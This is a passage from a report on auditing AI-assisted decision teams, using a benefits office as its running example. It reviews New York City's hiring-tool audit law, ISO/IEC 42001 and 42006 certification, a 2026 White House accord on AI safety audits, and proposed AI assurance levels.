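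That discretion makes compliance hard to measure. In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, used no such tool or concluded that the law did not cover them.

The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement of the law and published the results in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints but received only two in two years. Candidates who do not know that a tool scored them are unlikely to complain, and about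 three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline on the subject never reached the department.

Despite these gaps, the law sets a standard calculation that different auditors can repeat and compare, and reviews of decision teams have no such calculation. A similar law for benefits offices could require each office to publish its catch rate and wrongful override rate, with the sample sizes. It would have to specify who supplies the right answers, because an office could otherwise raise its catch rate by seeding only errors that are easy to catch.

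### Certifying a management system

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. The organisation sets objectives, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and monitors the results. It must also run internal audits at planned intervals, with auditors who can be objective about the work they examine. In a separate management review, the organisation's top managers consider the audit results, changes in circumstances and unfinished actions, and decide what to improve. The benefits office's governance committee could use its annual meeting for this review only if the office's top managers took part.

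When an audit finds a failure, the organisation has to look for the cause, act on it and check whether the action worked. This process is close to the review loop, and an office that already follows the standard can use it to handle findings about its caseworkers. But the standard leaves the organisation to choose most of its own targets. If the office aims only to train every caseworker and answer complaints within a month, it can meet both targets and pass its audits without learning how many of the AI's errors its caseworkers fail to catch.

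The office can close that gap itself by adopting an objective such as "caseworkers catch at least half of the AI's wrong recommendations to refuse". Under the standard, organisations should monitor their objectives, so an auditor could ask for the seeded-case results and what the office did about any bad ones.

An organisation may also pay an outside company to certify that it meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for these certifiers, including what their auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should allow for an audit. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, which prohibits certifiers from advising clients on how to set up the system they certify. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year in between, and none of these rules require the certifier to decide any claims again.

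A buyer should read the scope printed on a developer's certificate, because it may cover how the company builds its models in one location but not how an office uses them. The buyer can also ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the developer lists the controls it has adopted and explains any it has left out. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act, because the standard does not have the legal status of the harmonised standards being prepared for the Act.

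### The White House Accord

In the United States, the largest AI companies have voluntarily committed to outside audits. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers in the two-page text. A company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure problems are fixed.

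The structure resembles the three lines model, with the board committee placed where internal auditors recommend. The Accord, which Trump called morally binding, creates no new legal requirements, but it says that governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

The signatories have since agreed on deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. This order is awkward because a company may hire its auditor before it has standards to audit against. If the auditor helps write them, it will later have to judge its own work.

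Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

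Eleven days before the signing, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposed answers. Under its proposals, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and explain how their conclusions differ from one another's. The Accord does not set these conditions, so it would not rule out an evaluator such as Accenture, which Anthropic uses even though the two companies do other business together.

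The Accord helps the benefits office only indirectly. An external auditor might find that a company carefully tests its models for cyberattacks and biological threats, the main kinds of risk the Accord mentions. That finding would not show whether caseworkers notice when a model misreads a self-employed person's income.

### What a team audit can borrow from assurance levels

Readers of an audit also need to know how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. At lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation. This requires more access, which may include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power,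 minutes of governance meetings and interviews with staff.

A team audit at a benefits office could use a similar scale, though the levels do not transfer directly. The last column below shows one possible version, with times based on the office's caseload.

| Level | For AI companies | Possible counterpart in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline | Read the office's rules and its own error figures, and try an override: two people for a week |
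| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Draw a sample, interview staff, seed 100 claims and have experts re-decide 400: more than 500 hours |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Compare the office's log with letters held by 100 claimants and with tribunal records: perhaps 100 hours more |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible; auditors could rule out significant deception by the company | Probably unnecessary |

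The third level is easier to approach in a benefits office than in an AI company. If a company hid the results of a test, an auditor might have no other record of it. Claimants who are refused benefits have a letter saying so, so an office that removed awkward cases from its log would risk discovery. Whatever scale it uses, an audit report should state the level on its first page. Otherwise the public may mistake a week of reading documents for a thorough examination.

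Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to be published with the conditions it depends on, and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. After the benefits office changed its screen, its caseworkers caught 58% of seeded wrong refusals. The audit committee could publish that figure, noting that it applies only to the current model, claim form and screen, and to caseloads of up to twelve claims a day. If the developer replaced the model in March, the office would have to stop quoting the 58% until someone repeated the test, because the old result might not hold for the changed team.

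Their independence rules are stricter than those in most of the schemes above. They propose standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. A member of the benefits committee, for example, might have to wait two years before taking a job with the developer. They also urge governments to require audits when buying advanced AI for sensitive work, which would give a benefits agency more influence over its supplier than it has after signing the contract.

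Finally, they recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that supervises the auditors of listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. New York's experience supports the idea, because the weakness of the city's checks became clear only when another body repeated them. Reviewers of decision teams can start on a smaller scale. Every few years, the benefits committee could give a committee from another region fifty claims it has already examined, withhold its own verdicts, and publish how often the two committees disagree.
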